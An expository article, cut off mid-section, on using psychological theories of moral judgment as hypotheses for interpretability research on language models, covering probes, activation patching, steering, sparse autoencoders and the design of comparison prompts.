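# Cognitive-science models of moral judgment as hypotheses for interpreting neural networks

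## What psychologists propose and how researchers look inside a model

Cognitive-science models of moral judgment describe the mental steps by which a person comes to regard an act as right or wrong. Psychologists developed them to explain human judgment and tested them with questionnaires, brain scans and studies of patients with brain injuries. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, now also answer moral questions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, can record and change a model's internal numbers, and some have used the psychologists' models as hypotheses. For example, if people condemn an act partly because of what they think the culprit believed, a network that condemns the same act may also contain information about the culprit's belief. It is still an open question whether theories of the human mind can tell researchers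 what to look for in a network, and the answer may differ from theory to theory.

### Three accounts of one accident

*Moral Thinking* (Young, 2013) describes a case from experiments on moral judgment. Grace and a coworker are touring a chemical factory, and Grace stops to pour them both some coffee. Beside the coffee is a container of poison mislabelled "sugar". Grace spoons some into her coworker's cup, and the coworker drinks it and dies. How does an observer get from these facts about Grace to a moral judgment of her?

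Dual-process theorists propose that moral judgment involves two processes, one fast and automatic, the other slow and controlled, which can conflict. In psychologist Joshua Greene's version, automatic emotional reactions produce deontological judgments (some acts are wrong whatever good comes of them) and controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones (the right act is the one with the best results). *On the Wrong Track* treats these as two separate empirical claims, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Greene's best-known cases are dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Gvozdic, Moutier and colleagues (2016), in *Priming Children’s Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training*, extended the model to accidents by hypothesizing that the observer feels an immediate aversion to Grace for causing the death, works out that she meant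 no harm, and must suppress the aversion to judge her by that second evaluation. Here the slow process sets the consequence aside, whereas in Greene's dilemmas it adds up the consequences. Patil and Trémolière (2021), in *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms*, describe much the same conflict but take no position on which response comes first.

Appraisal theory explains emotion through appraisal, which *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) defines as a process that detects and assesses what the environment means for a person's well-being. The person evaluates an event on several dimensions: whether it helps or obstructs what they care about, who or what caused it, how certain it is, whether they can do anything about it and, for some theorists, whether anyone intended it. The pattern of these evaluations determines the emotion. An observer of Grace's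 case sees her as the cause of a terrible outcome, but someone can cause harm without being responsible for it, like the girl in *Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany* (Bender, Spada and colleagues, 2012) who slips and drops a glass. That paper links anger to harm for which another person is responsible and sadness to harm that arises from circumstances. An observer who attributes the death to the label should therefore feel sad rather than angry. Explaining a lenient verdict also requires a link from emotion or appraisal to moral judgment. *Appraisal processes in moral judgment* (Landy and Kupfer, 2023) suggests that moral judgment may also depend on appraisals, while *Emotion and moral judgment* (Avramova and Inbar) describes the extent of emotion's role as still under debate.

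Young's own research emphasizes mindreading, the attribution of beliefs, intentions and motives to other people, which psychologists also call theory of mind. On this account, the observer first encodes Grace's belief that the powder is sugar, then combines it with the outcome, giving the belief more weight. Any remaining blame may also concern the belief, if the observer thinks Grace was careless to trust the label. In the reverse case, the powder is sugar but the label reads "toxic", and Grace spoons it into the coffee anyway. Nobody is hurt, yet the account predicts that observers will blame Grace more than in the fatal version, as nearly all of Young's participants did.

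An observer could do all of these things at once. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) separates models of what information guides a judgment from models of which psychological process produces it. Mindreading accounts are mostly about information, dual-process accounts are mostly about process, and appraisal theories address both. This distinction matters when applying the theories to a network, because a trace of Grace's false belief inside a model would fit the mindreading account and the accident version of the dual-process account equally well. In the dual-process account, too, something has to represent Grace's innocent intention before it can compete with the aversion.

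Moral Foundations Theory describes what moral concerns there are. In *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), Graham, Haidt and colleagues list care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a candidate sixth. They also hold that intuition comes before reasoning. The list is open to revision, and in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues have since divided fairness into equality and proportionality.

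### From a prompt to a moral verdict

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for this task. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives the toy prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The model's moral verdict is whichever continuation, "justified" or "wrong", it assigns the higher probability.

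Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out the machinery in between. The model splits the prompt into word pieces and looks each one up in a table, which supplies a vector, a long list of numbers. This is the first hidden state at that position. A stack of layers then revises it. Leaving out some rescaling, the hidden state *h* at one position changes in each layer by simple addition:

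*h* (after the layer) = *h* (before the layer) + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward neurons

An attention head brings in information from earlier word pieces. One part of the head determines which positions it draws on, and another determines what it carries over from them. The feed-forward neurons then process each position separately. Each neuron activates when the hidden state contains a certain pattern, and adds its own vector to it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next word piece.

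In the toy prompt, the model produces its answer from the hidden state at the last word, "morally". Neurons cannot move information between positions, so attention heads must bring information about the theft and the dying child there. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so a researcher can treat the final state as a sum of contributions and ask what happens when one of them changes.

The same design also shows where the psychological theories may fit badly. A person can take longer over a hard case, but a transformer puts every word piece through the same number of layers, so "fast" and "slow" have no obvious counterpart within a single step. Appraisal, by definition, concerns the appraiser's own well-being, and it is unclear whether a network has any, though its training text describes many people who do. A theory can still supply a short list of quantities (the belief, the cause,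 the outcome) and a prediction about how they combine. That helps a good deal, because researchers would otherwise have to sift through thousands of components without knowing what any of them might be for.

### Four ways of looking inside

Most of the methods need something to compare the prompt with. Changing "for" to "from" gives "Stealing medicine from a dying child is morally". The two prompts form a minimal pair, meaning they are the same except for one small, chosen difference. Suppose a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.10 and "justified" 0.20 after the "for" version, and 0.40 and 0.01 after the "from" version. A common score for the verdict is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "wrong" to that of "justified". The score is −0.69 for the first prompt and 3.69 for the second, and something inside the model produces this gap of 4.38.

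A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from hidden states. The researcher labels a few hundred phrases about conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, records the hidden state at the last word piece of each phrase after some layer, and fits a weighted sum of its numbers that separates the two groups. If the same sum also separates phrases not used in the fitting, the hidden state at that layer contains information that correlates with the label and that a very simple calculation can extract. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe is not part of the model. The label can also coincide with a simpler property, which the probe may detect instead. If all the unacceptable phrases contained "from" and all the acceptable ones "for", a probe with a perfect score might have learned only to tell the two prepositions apart.

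Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information it carries. The researcher runs the model on the "from" prompt and saves the output of one attention head, then runs the "for" prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. Suppose the model now gives "wrong" and "justified" equal probabilities of 0.15. The score has risen from −0.69 to 0, so copying a single head has closed about 16 per cent of the gap between the two prompts. (The percentages for all the heads need not add up to 100, since later layers react to changes in earlier ones.) This result is causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot give, but it does not show what the head responds to. Liga and colleagues name three candidates: moral content, the judgment of conduct by any norm, or the word "morally", which ends both prompts and so cannot be ruled out by comparing them. They also caution that the result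 depends on how the researcher pairs the prompts and scores the answer, and that patching can produce convincing evidence for the wrong part of the model.

Steering shifts a model's hidden states along a direction, a vector that a researcher takes to represent a concept. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that models represent many concepts this way. To get a direction for condemnation, a researcher can average the hidden states for many condemned acts and subtract the average for many accepted ones. Steering replaces the hidden state *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. If "wrong" then becomes likelier than "justified" for the medicine thief, adding the direction is enough to change the verdict. However, the model may ordinarily reach its verdicts by another route, and a large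 α can produce hidden states that no normal text would. A researcher can also add the same vector on a prompt about an arithmetic mistake. If "wrong" becomes likelier there too, the direction represents something broader than morality, or only the word itself. Removing the direction from the hidden state tests whether the model's verdict depends on it.

In each of these methods the researcher decides beforehand which contrast to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. The reason for having one, as Zhang and colleagues explain, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, with the result that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, separate network to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors out of a large learned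 set:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃ + …

Here the *f*s are the features, and nearly all of the weights *a* are zero for any one word piece. For the toy prompt, a researcher might find one active feature that also responds to texts about burglary, another that responds to illness, and a third that responds to moral vocabulary. This can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to test. But the researcher infers the names "burglary" and "illness" from examples, and a feature that is active during a moral verdict may not contribute to it. Testing that requires switching the feature off and checking whether the answer changes. Liga and colleagues add that a feature is a coordinate in an approximation, not an established concept, and that the method misses whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

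The same toy prompt can also need different handling in different models. A base model has learned only from text and continues whatever it receives, so an unfinished sentence suits it. An instruction-tuned model is the same model after further training to follow instructions, and its users normally reach it through a chat format. Asked about the theft in that format, it may well begin its reply with "This" or "It", so the probability of "wrong" as the next word is a poor measure of its verdict. Liga and colleagues give both kinds of model the bare text without the chat format, which makes the scores comparable but means running the tuned model in a way that few of its users do. Comparing the two models can help show where a component came from. If the component already does its job in the base model, the later training did not create it. If it appears only in the tuned model, it may owe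 more to how the developers wanted the model to talk about morality than to the human writing the model first learned from.

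## Turning a psychological theory into a prediction about a network

Young formulated the mindreading account of Grace's case in terms of beliefs and outcomes. Like the dual-process and appraisal accounts, it does not refer to attention heads or hidden states. Before researchers can look for any of these mechanisms in a language model, they have to decide what it would look like there, and different decisions lead to different experiments.

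### Marr's three levels

A common starting point is the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between three levels of describing a system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition. It could add columns of digits and carry, or count up one cent at a time, and either procedure could run on gears or on a chip. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply these levels to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

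Researchers can inspect the parts of a language model, but their understanding has a gap at the middle of Marr's three levels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they understand the substrate of these models very well, but not the cognitive procedure behind the models' decisions. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls it a trivial use of Marr's levels to identify this procedure with the arithmetic in the model's code, because that leaves out what the vectors represent.

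The psychological theories belong to different levels, roughly following Guglielmo's distinction between information and process. The mindreading account is computational except for its claim about the order of the steps. Moral Foundations Theory, as a list of concerns, is also computational. Dual-process theory is almost entirely algorithmic, and appraisal theory is both computational and algorithmic. Findings about brain regions belong to the implementation level, and there is little reason to expect them to carry over to a network.

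A researcher can test a computational claim without opening the model at all, by changing Grace's belief or the outcome and seeing how far each moves the verdict. Algorithmic claims are harder. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that a model may solve the same task as a person with quite different representations and steps, so that a good match in behaviour leaves the mechanism open. (Ku and colleagues add that in neural networks the line between procedure and parts is itself blurred.)

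Shah and colleagues also stress the linking hypothesis, the assumption about which measurement on the model corresponds to which measurement on people. For example, a researcher could look for the "slow, controlled" process in the later layers, or in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) cites a study in which the two processes instead resemble learning from the prompt and learning stored in the network's weights. A theory can fit the model under one linking hypothesis but not another. If nothing turns up in the later layers, the theory may be wrong about the model, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong place.

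### Present, used, arranged

If a researcher reports that a model "tracks Grace's belief", the claim could mean any of three things, each harder to establish than the last.

The weakest prediction is that the hidden state contains information about the belief. A probe can show this, but probes can also succeed on a model that has never been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had run many comparisons without correcting for the number. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple probe on the model's hidden states for 300 sentences of film reviews could tell positive from negative better than chance. Even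 with random weights, hidden states contain much information about which words are in a sentence, and that may be all a probe needs. A probe for Grace's belief should therefore do clearly better on the trained model than on an untrained copy.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal to count a system as representing something in a given task only if it uses the information. Researchers can test for such use by patching activations or removing directions. A positive result is fairly informative, but a negative one is less so because networks often contain redundant pathways that take over when a researcher disables one of them.

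The strongest claim is that the network's parts are arranged as the theory describes. Finding a component that affects the verdict does not establish this. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies stop there without establishing what operation the component performs. They cite work on factual recall in which researchers located the layers that carried a fact, but intervening on those layers was not an effective way to edit the fact.

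To test an arrangement, researchers write the theory as a small algorithm and check whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. Suppose the mindreading account becomes

blame = 3 × (she believes it is poison) + 1 × (someone dies)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The fatal accident scores 1 and the harmless attempt scores 3. Now the researcher runs the model on the accident, but replaces one part of its hidden state with the same part from the attempt. If that part holds Grace's belief, the model should respond as it does to a murder, with blame of 4, because the belief now comes from the attempt and the death from the accident. If the part holds the finished verdict, blame should be 3. If it holds the outcome, blame should drop to 0. A yes-or-no verdict would not separate 4 from 3, so the researcher needs a graded score. *A Philosophical Introduction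 to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual summary, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of such swaps that have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

Even perfect accuracy can mislead. The test needs a map that translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They reached 100 per cent accuracy even on language models with random weights, in a task about working out which person in a sentence receives something, so the accuracy came from the map. Restricting the map to linear functions removes the problem but assumes that the model stores the information linearly, which is probably not true of every concept.

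A restricted test may still not single out one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two different algorithms for this task both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different placements. Larger networks allowed more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once allowed fewer. Language models are very large and trained on a very wide range of tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. If a study concludes that a network's parts are arranged as a theory says, it seems safest to take this to mean that the theory fitted better than the rivals tested. The choice of rivals is therefore important.

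### Predictions and their rivals

For dual-process theory a serious rival comes from research on people. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, modelled decisions from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whether a driverless car should stay in its lane or swerve, and therefore who dies. Their hybrid model gives each side of the road a value *v*:

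*v* = (summed worth of everyone on that side) + (summed adjustments for moral rules)

The adjustments include a penalty if saving that side requires the car to swerve, and another if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The chance of saving the left side depends only on the difference between the two values:

ln [P(left) / P(right)] = *v*(left) − *v*(right)

This model, like Greene's, includes both consequences and rules, but it only adds their effects together. If the penalty for swerving is 0.6, deleting it moves the log ratio by 0.6 in every dilemma, whoever is on the road. A network that worked this way would still contain separate information about consequences and about rules, so finding both kinds of information is not evidence of two processes. The evidence has to come from comparing dilemmas where the rule and the consequences favour different answers with dilemmas where they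 agree. A dual-process theorist should expect some component to matter in the first kind and do little in the second. If the theorist holds that the two responses simply add up, the experiment can't distinguish that theory from the additive model.

The rivals to the other two theories are cruder, but a language model could easily fit them. Each rival in the table would produce much the same verdicts as the theory beside it.

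| Theory | Prediction about the network | Rival | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-process | Some components push towards "wrong" because of the act, others towards "justified" because of the lives saved, and a further component settles conflicts | One score that adds up consequences and rule violations | Disabling the further component changes verdicts in conflict cases only. Under the rival, disabling a part shifts the score equally whether or not there is a conflict |
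| Appraisal | The hidden state holds separate evaluations, such as how bad the event is and who is responsible, and the verdict depends on them | A single good–bad dimension | Strengthening "another person is responsible" while badness stays fixed moves the model from sadness towards anger, and towards "wrong". Under the rival, neither changes |
| Mindreading | The hidden state holds what Grace believes, apart from what is true, and the verdict depends on it | Association with the word on the label, "sugar" or "toxic" | Either Grace or the tour guide reads a notice that the container marked "sugar" holds poison. Blame for Grace rises only if she is the reader, and copying the belief information between the two prompts carries the difference over. Under the rival, the verdicts match |

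None of these observations would be conclusive. Transformers contain many non-linear steps, so the effect of disabling a component will vary somewhat between dilemmas for reasons unrelated to moral conflict. The dual-process row therefore needs a comparison with non-moral choices in which two considerations also conflict.

Another rival to the mindreading account accepts that the model represents intentions but reverses the causal order, so that the moral judgment influences the representation of intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes Joshua Knobe's experiment about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring about its side effect on the environment. When the side effect was harmful, 82 per cent of participants judged that the chairman brought it about intentionally. When it was beneficial, 77 per cent judged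 that he did not. One plausible reading is that people sometimes make the moral judgment first and it affects how they see the intention. In a network, information about intention and wrongness would be correlated under either order, so a probe could not distinguish the two. Researchers could distinguish them by patching each representation in turn and checking whether the other changes. The architecture helps a little, because later layers cannot influence earlier ones within a single pass.

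### Arguments for and against borrowing from psychology

The main reason to expect a theory of people to fit a network is the network's training text. Ku and colleagues argue that predicting the next word accurately requires implicit inferences about the events a text describes, as well as about which words go together. Much of the training text records people blaming and excusing one another. A model would probably be better at predicting whether an advice columnist will forgive someone if it picked up on what the columnist noticed. This is a good argument at the computational level, where it suggests that the model's verdicts will depend on roughly the same facts as people's do. It is much weaker at the algorithmic level, since many procedures could produce the same predictions.

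The training objective also affects a network's behaviour in ways that no theory of human judgment would predict. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A network's moral verdict could similarly depend on how often a phrase appears in its training text.

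Psychological theories also come with experiments. Shah and colleagues note that cognitive scientists design their conditions to tell competing hypotheses apart, so a few conditions matter far more than the average result. Young's versions of the factory story vary Grace's belief and the outcome independently. Someone collecting moral scenarios from the internet would find plenty of murders and accidents but probably few failed poisonings, where belief and outcome differ. Méloux and colleagues mention that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, and a theory helps with this too. Vilas and colleagues describe a precedent in neuroscience. Researchers had long known which regions of the brain process speech, but they understood what each region contributed only after someone proposed the steps involved.

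Psychologists' indirect measures can also be useful, because developers train chatbots to answer sensitive questions carefully. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, GPT-4 warned against stereotyping. But in a test that Ku and colleagues describe, the same model had to pair words with "Julia" or "Ben", and it often paired "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "office" and "salary" with Ben. An instruction-tuned model's stated moral principles may similarly be a poor guide to what determines its verdicts.

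Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make the most general objection in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and argue that familiar names hide the difference. For example, researchers once found a single unit in a network that correlated with whether a review was positive, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather use a new word for such a unit, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. They also point to the chess program AlphaZero. Researchers extracted concepts from it that were new to human players, then taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that larger models will converge on human concepts, and argue that superhuman systems will move further away from them.

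The chess example applies only partly to language models, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and a language model learns from what people wrote. It also isn't clear what it would mean to judge Grace's blame at a superhuman level. The warning about names still applies, since finding a direction that separates condemned from accepted acts isn't enough to show that the direction represents condemnation.

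Other objections concern what a network lacks. Some experiments on moral judgment rely on bodily sensations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites reports that people judged more harshly after drinking something bitter, or after a hypnotic suggestion to feel queasy at a harmless word. A researcher can put the word "bitter" in a prompt, but that tests what the model learned about bitterness from text. Experiments that put people under time pressure also have no direct equivalent, because a transformer runs through a fixed stack of layers and can't be hurried. Shah and colleagues add that children learn by interacting with other people and the physical world, while a model learns from a fixed body of text. These differences are a bigger problem for dual-process and appraisal theories than for the mindreading account, which requires only that the story contain evidence of what Grace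 believes.

Researchers also risk finding only what they were looking for. Hewitt and colleagues think researchers are biased towards seeing human-like things in networks, and the results on random networks show how easily the methods can produce such findings. Vilas and colleagues suggest asking how likely a test would be to show that a mechanism is absent if it were absent. A probe for "automatic aversion" that succeeds on every model, trained or not, fails that standard.

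### Searching without a theory, or building one in

Some interpretability researchers try to avoid the bias by starting from the network. They break it into small elements, observe and perturb them, and work upwards without a prior theory. Vilas and colleagues answer that this approach also has assumptions, though less visible ones, because someone still chooses the components, behaviours and perturbations, and a human still interprets the result. They compare it with the effort to map every connection in the brain, which one critic they quote said had "overpromised and underdelivered". Starting from the parts does not remove the ambiguity either. In the tiny network that Méloux and colleagues studied, 85 sub-networks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had over 500 consistent interpretations on average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders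 found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

A compromise is to use an unconstrained network to find where a theory falls short. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, did this with 12 million Moral Machine decisions about pedestrians. A model that only added up the worth of the people and animals on each side predicted 73.2 per cent of held-out choices, and adding penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing raised this to 76.3. A neural network with no theory built in reached 77.4. They then examined the dilemmas where the network did much better than the theory-based model. In one, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally and a cat legally. People saved the woman 78 per cent of the time, the network predicted 80, and the theory-based model predicted 41, because it could not treat choices between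 humans and animals differently from other choices. Adding six features of this sort raised the theory-based model's overall accuracy to 77.1 per cent.

The opposite approach is to build the theory into the network. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer with only 104,000 parameters on Moral Machine decisions. Each input vector combines a type of character, such as a doctor or a criminal, with the number of such characters and which of the two outcomes they belong to. The model receives no text. This format expresses the researchers' hypothesis that moral computation consists of identifying who is affected, counting them and resolving their competing interests. The model, which has two layers of two attention heads each, correctly predicted 77.1 per cent of decisions on scenarios not used in training.

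That figure does little to support the hypothesis, because Agrawal and colleagues got practically the same accuracy from a simple equation and from a network with no such structure. The comparison is rough, since the data differ somewhat. The format also can't represent what anyone believed or intended, so it can't be used to test the mindreading account.

The model's small size let Goel and colleagues examine its internals in detail. Attention patterns related to criminal status were concentrated in the first layer, and those related to humans versus animals in the second. These patterns are correlated with the model's preferences, which is better evidence that the information is present than that the model uses it. For a causal test, they estimated from the trained model how much weight it gave each character, and labelled every dilemma by the side with the larger weighted total. They then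 searched the second layer for neurons that carried this label and settled on 45 out of 256. A simple classifier recovered the label from those neurons' output about 95 per cent of the time. Switching them off reduced the agreement between the model's choices and the labels only from 92.1 to 90.8 per cent, when always giving the more common answer would have scored 77.7. Switching off random sets of the same size had almost no effect, so the neurons do contribute something, but they accounted for only about 8 per cent of the model's margin over that baseline. Either the model relies mostly on other parts to make its choices, or other parts compensate for the loss.

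*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a more direct way to build a theory into a network, by training it until its internal states respond to swaps as a chosen algorithm's would. A network trained this way cannot show that ordinary language models work the same way, but it could be useful for checking the methods. Vilas and colleagues recommend trying them on systems whose design is already known. A researcher who had trained one network to combine belief with outcome, and another to ignore belief, would know what result a sound test should give for each.

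## Choosing comparison prompts: moral content, other norms and the word "morally"

Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary language model reaches its moral verdicts. A researcher who suspects that a component is specifically moral therefore needs comparison prompts on which a moral component should do little. Many studies use neutral text, which differs from moral text in several ways at once. It has no moral content, it usually doesn't judge what anyone did, and it rarely contains words such as "morally". A component could respond to any of these differences. If it affects the verdict on a rude remark as much as the verdict on a theft, it is a domain-general component, one that does the same work in moral and non-moral tasks. (Components that help a model follow a character's false belief raise the same question, since they may also help with tasks that involve no beliefs.)

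### Neurons labelled as moral

In *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits*, Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) used 240 pairs of moral and immoral statements to search for neurons specialised in one of the moral foundations, which included liberty. According to COAI's *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, a preliminary account of the same work, a "moral neuron" had to be more active on the moral statement than on its immoral partner in at least 55 to 60 per cent of pairs, and the difference had to exceed a small threshold. Care and sanctity had the most such neurons. When the researchers set care neurons to zero, some models wrote less empathetic responses. Schacht and Lanquillon take such results as evidence of "discrete sub-circuits that influence moral outputs".

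Over 240 pairs, about 7 in 100 neurons with no real difference in response would reach 55 per cent by luck, and language models have a great many neurons. The threshold on the size of the difference removes some of these. The wording of the pairs is a bigger problem. One pair sets "One should always come to the aid of a stranger in distress" against a statement beginning "It's acceptable to ignore". A neuron that distinguishes obligation from permission could pass the test on such pairs. So could one that distinguishes good advice from bad, and it might respond just as strongly to advice about backing up files. The project included a smaller set of morally neutral statements, but they could reveal such a neuron only if they also came in pairs of good and bad advice.

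The evidence from switching neurons off is also hard to interpret. The researchers scored the models' responses with a probe they had trained to tell moral from neutral text. A lower score means a response looks less like the moral examples, which could result from a change of tone or a loss of coherence. COAI reports that switching neurons off sometimes affected grammar, and that some sanctity neurons overlapped with punctuation patterns.

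Another approach is to label neurons by what they generally respond to. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) listed the neurons that were unusually active in one instruction-tuned model on 54 prompts. Most of the prompts were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. An automatic system had already written a short description of each neuron. The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word from a list that included "moral", "harm", "safety" and "fair". They excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used such words in an unrelated sense. In each group of prompts, about 5 per cent of the listed neurons were ethics-related. Among the ten highest-scoring neurons, the share was about four times as high in the two groups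 of trolley prompts and about twice as high in the other groups.

Without matched non-moral prompts, it is impossible to say whether 5 per cent is a lot, as Dasdan and colleagues acknowledge. A question about where to install a smoke alarm might activate many neurons described with "safety" and "harm". The labels can also miss relevant neurons, since one described as medical may carry the decisive fact in a dilemma about a hospital. The position of the first ethics-related neuron was an unreliable guide too. It came 78th when the prompt asked the model to rank Haidt's moral foundations, and second when it asked how active the United States should be in world affairs. Dasdan and colleagues did not switch any neurons off and make no claim about which ones affect the verdict.

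### One capacity for judging conduct, or two

These studies don't compare moral rules with other rules of conduct, a distinction psychologists have long argued about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces the argument to experiments that Elliot Turiel began in the 1970s. Turiel and his collaborators told children about clear moral transgressions, such as one child hitting another, and clear conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to school. Children usually judged both to be wrong. The researchers then asked whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong at another school. Most children, often before their fourth birthday, said that hitting would be wrong in both cases but that breaking a convention would not. They explained that hitting hurts someone, but justified the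 conventional rules by citing social expectations or what people in authority had said. Turiel concluded that morality and convention are distinct domains of thought.

Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, argue that the mind would then have two separate stores of rules. Rules in the moral store would concern harm, justice or rights, and people would treat them as serious, valid everywhere and independent of authority. They contrast this with a theory by Sripada and Stich, in which a single system acquires norms of any content from the community and motivates people to obey them and punish violators. On that theory, the answers to Turiel's questions need not fall into two fixed combinations. For example, people might hold that a rule about food is independent of authority and that breaking it harms no one.

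Kelly and Stich think the evidence favours the single system. In one study, poorer participants in Brazil and the United States judged that privately cleaning a toilet with the national flag was seriously wrong whatever the authorities said, and they held to many such judgments even when they agreed that nobody was harmed. Earlier research in India had similar findings: participants condemned a son for eating chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel's side replied that these participants believed the meal would deprive the father's soul of salvation, so for them it did cause harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open question whether Turiel's criteria identify moral judgments at all.

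Brain scans cannot easily settle the dispute. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* describes distinct patterns of activity for moral reasoning. But a distinct pattern, like a successful probe, shows only that information is present. Mechanisms shared with other kinds of judgment could still produce the moral judgment.

The dispute is useful for interpretability whichever side is right, because it suggests comparing a model's moral verdicts on conduct with its verdicts by some other standard. If the model had separate domains, some components should affect its verdicts on hitting but have little effect on its verdicts on bad manners. Of the earlier studies of moral components that Liga and colleagues cite, only *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for a direction for each moral foundation, makes this kind of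 comparison.

### Building the comparison

Liga and colleagues designed their prompts to separate moral content both from judging conduct by norms in general and from the word "morally". They wrote minimal pairs of short phrases, each pair with a better and a worse version. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which category each belonged to. The researchers kept a pair if at least four annotators agreed on which version was better and on whether the difference was moral, a matter of another norm, or neither. The median moral rating also had to be high for moral pairs and low for the rest. This left 227 pairs.

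| Standard | Example (better / worse) | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
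| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

The annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the 107 pairs about other norms an average of 0.2. The two groups use the same sentence patterns and equally small edits, so the form of the phrases is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

Each phrase appears in two prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other, without the cue word, ending in "is". Both prompts begin by saying that a sunny day at the beach is good and a flat tyre on the highway is bad, because a model could otherwise continue a bare "is" with almost anything. The score is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 negative ones. The difference in score between the two phrases in a pair measures how strongly the model prefers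 the better one.

The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, 14 in total. They wrote down their hypotheses before running any model on the new pairs.

### Why effects have to become shares

The researchers patch each attention head in turn from the better version of a pair into the worse one and record how much the score changes.

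A larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones is not enough to show that a head is moral. Liga and colleagues used this test in an earlier search, with 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones about such things as the weather in Paris. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads passed, an implausibly high 86 per cent. Nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral pairs, 2.25 times as large on average. When the researchers instead compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms, which had the same ending and answer words, the average effects were almost equal, with a ratio of 1.03. The excess therefore came from something other than moral content, such as the ending of the prompts or the choice of answer words.

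To correct for this, they divide each head's effect by the sum of the effects of all heads on the same pair, ignoring plus and minus signs:

share of a head = |effect of that head| / sum of |effects| over all heads

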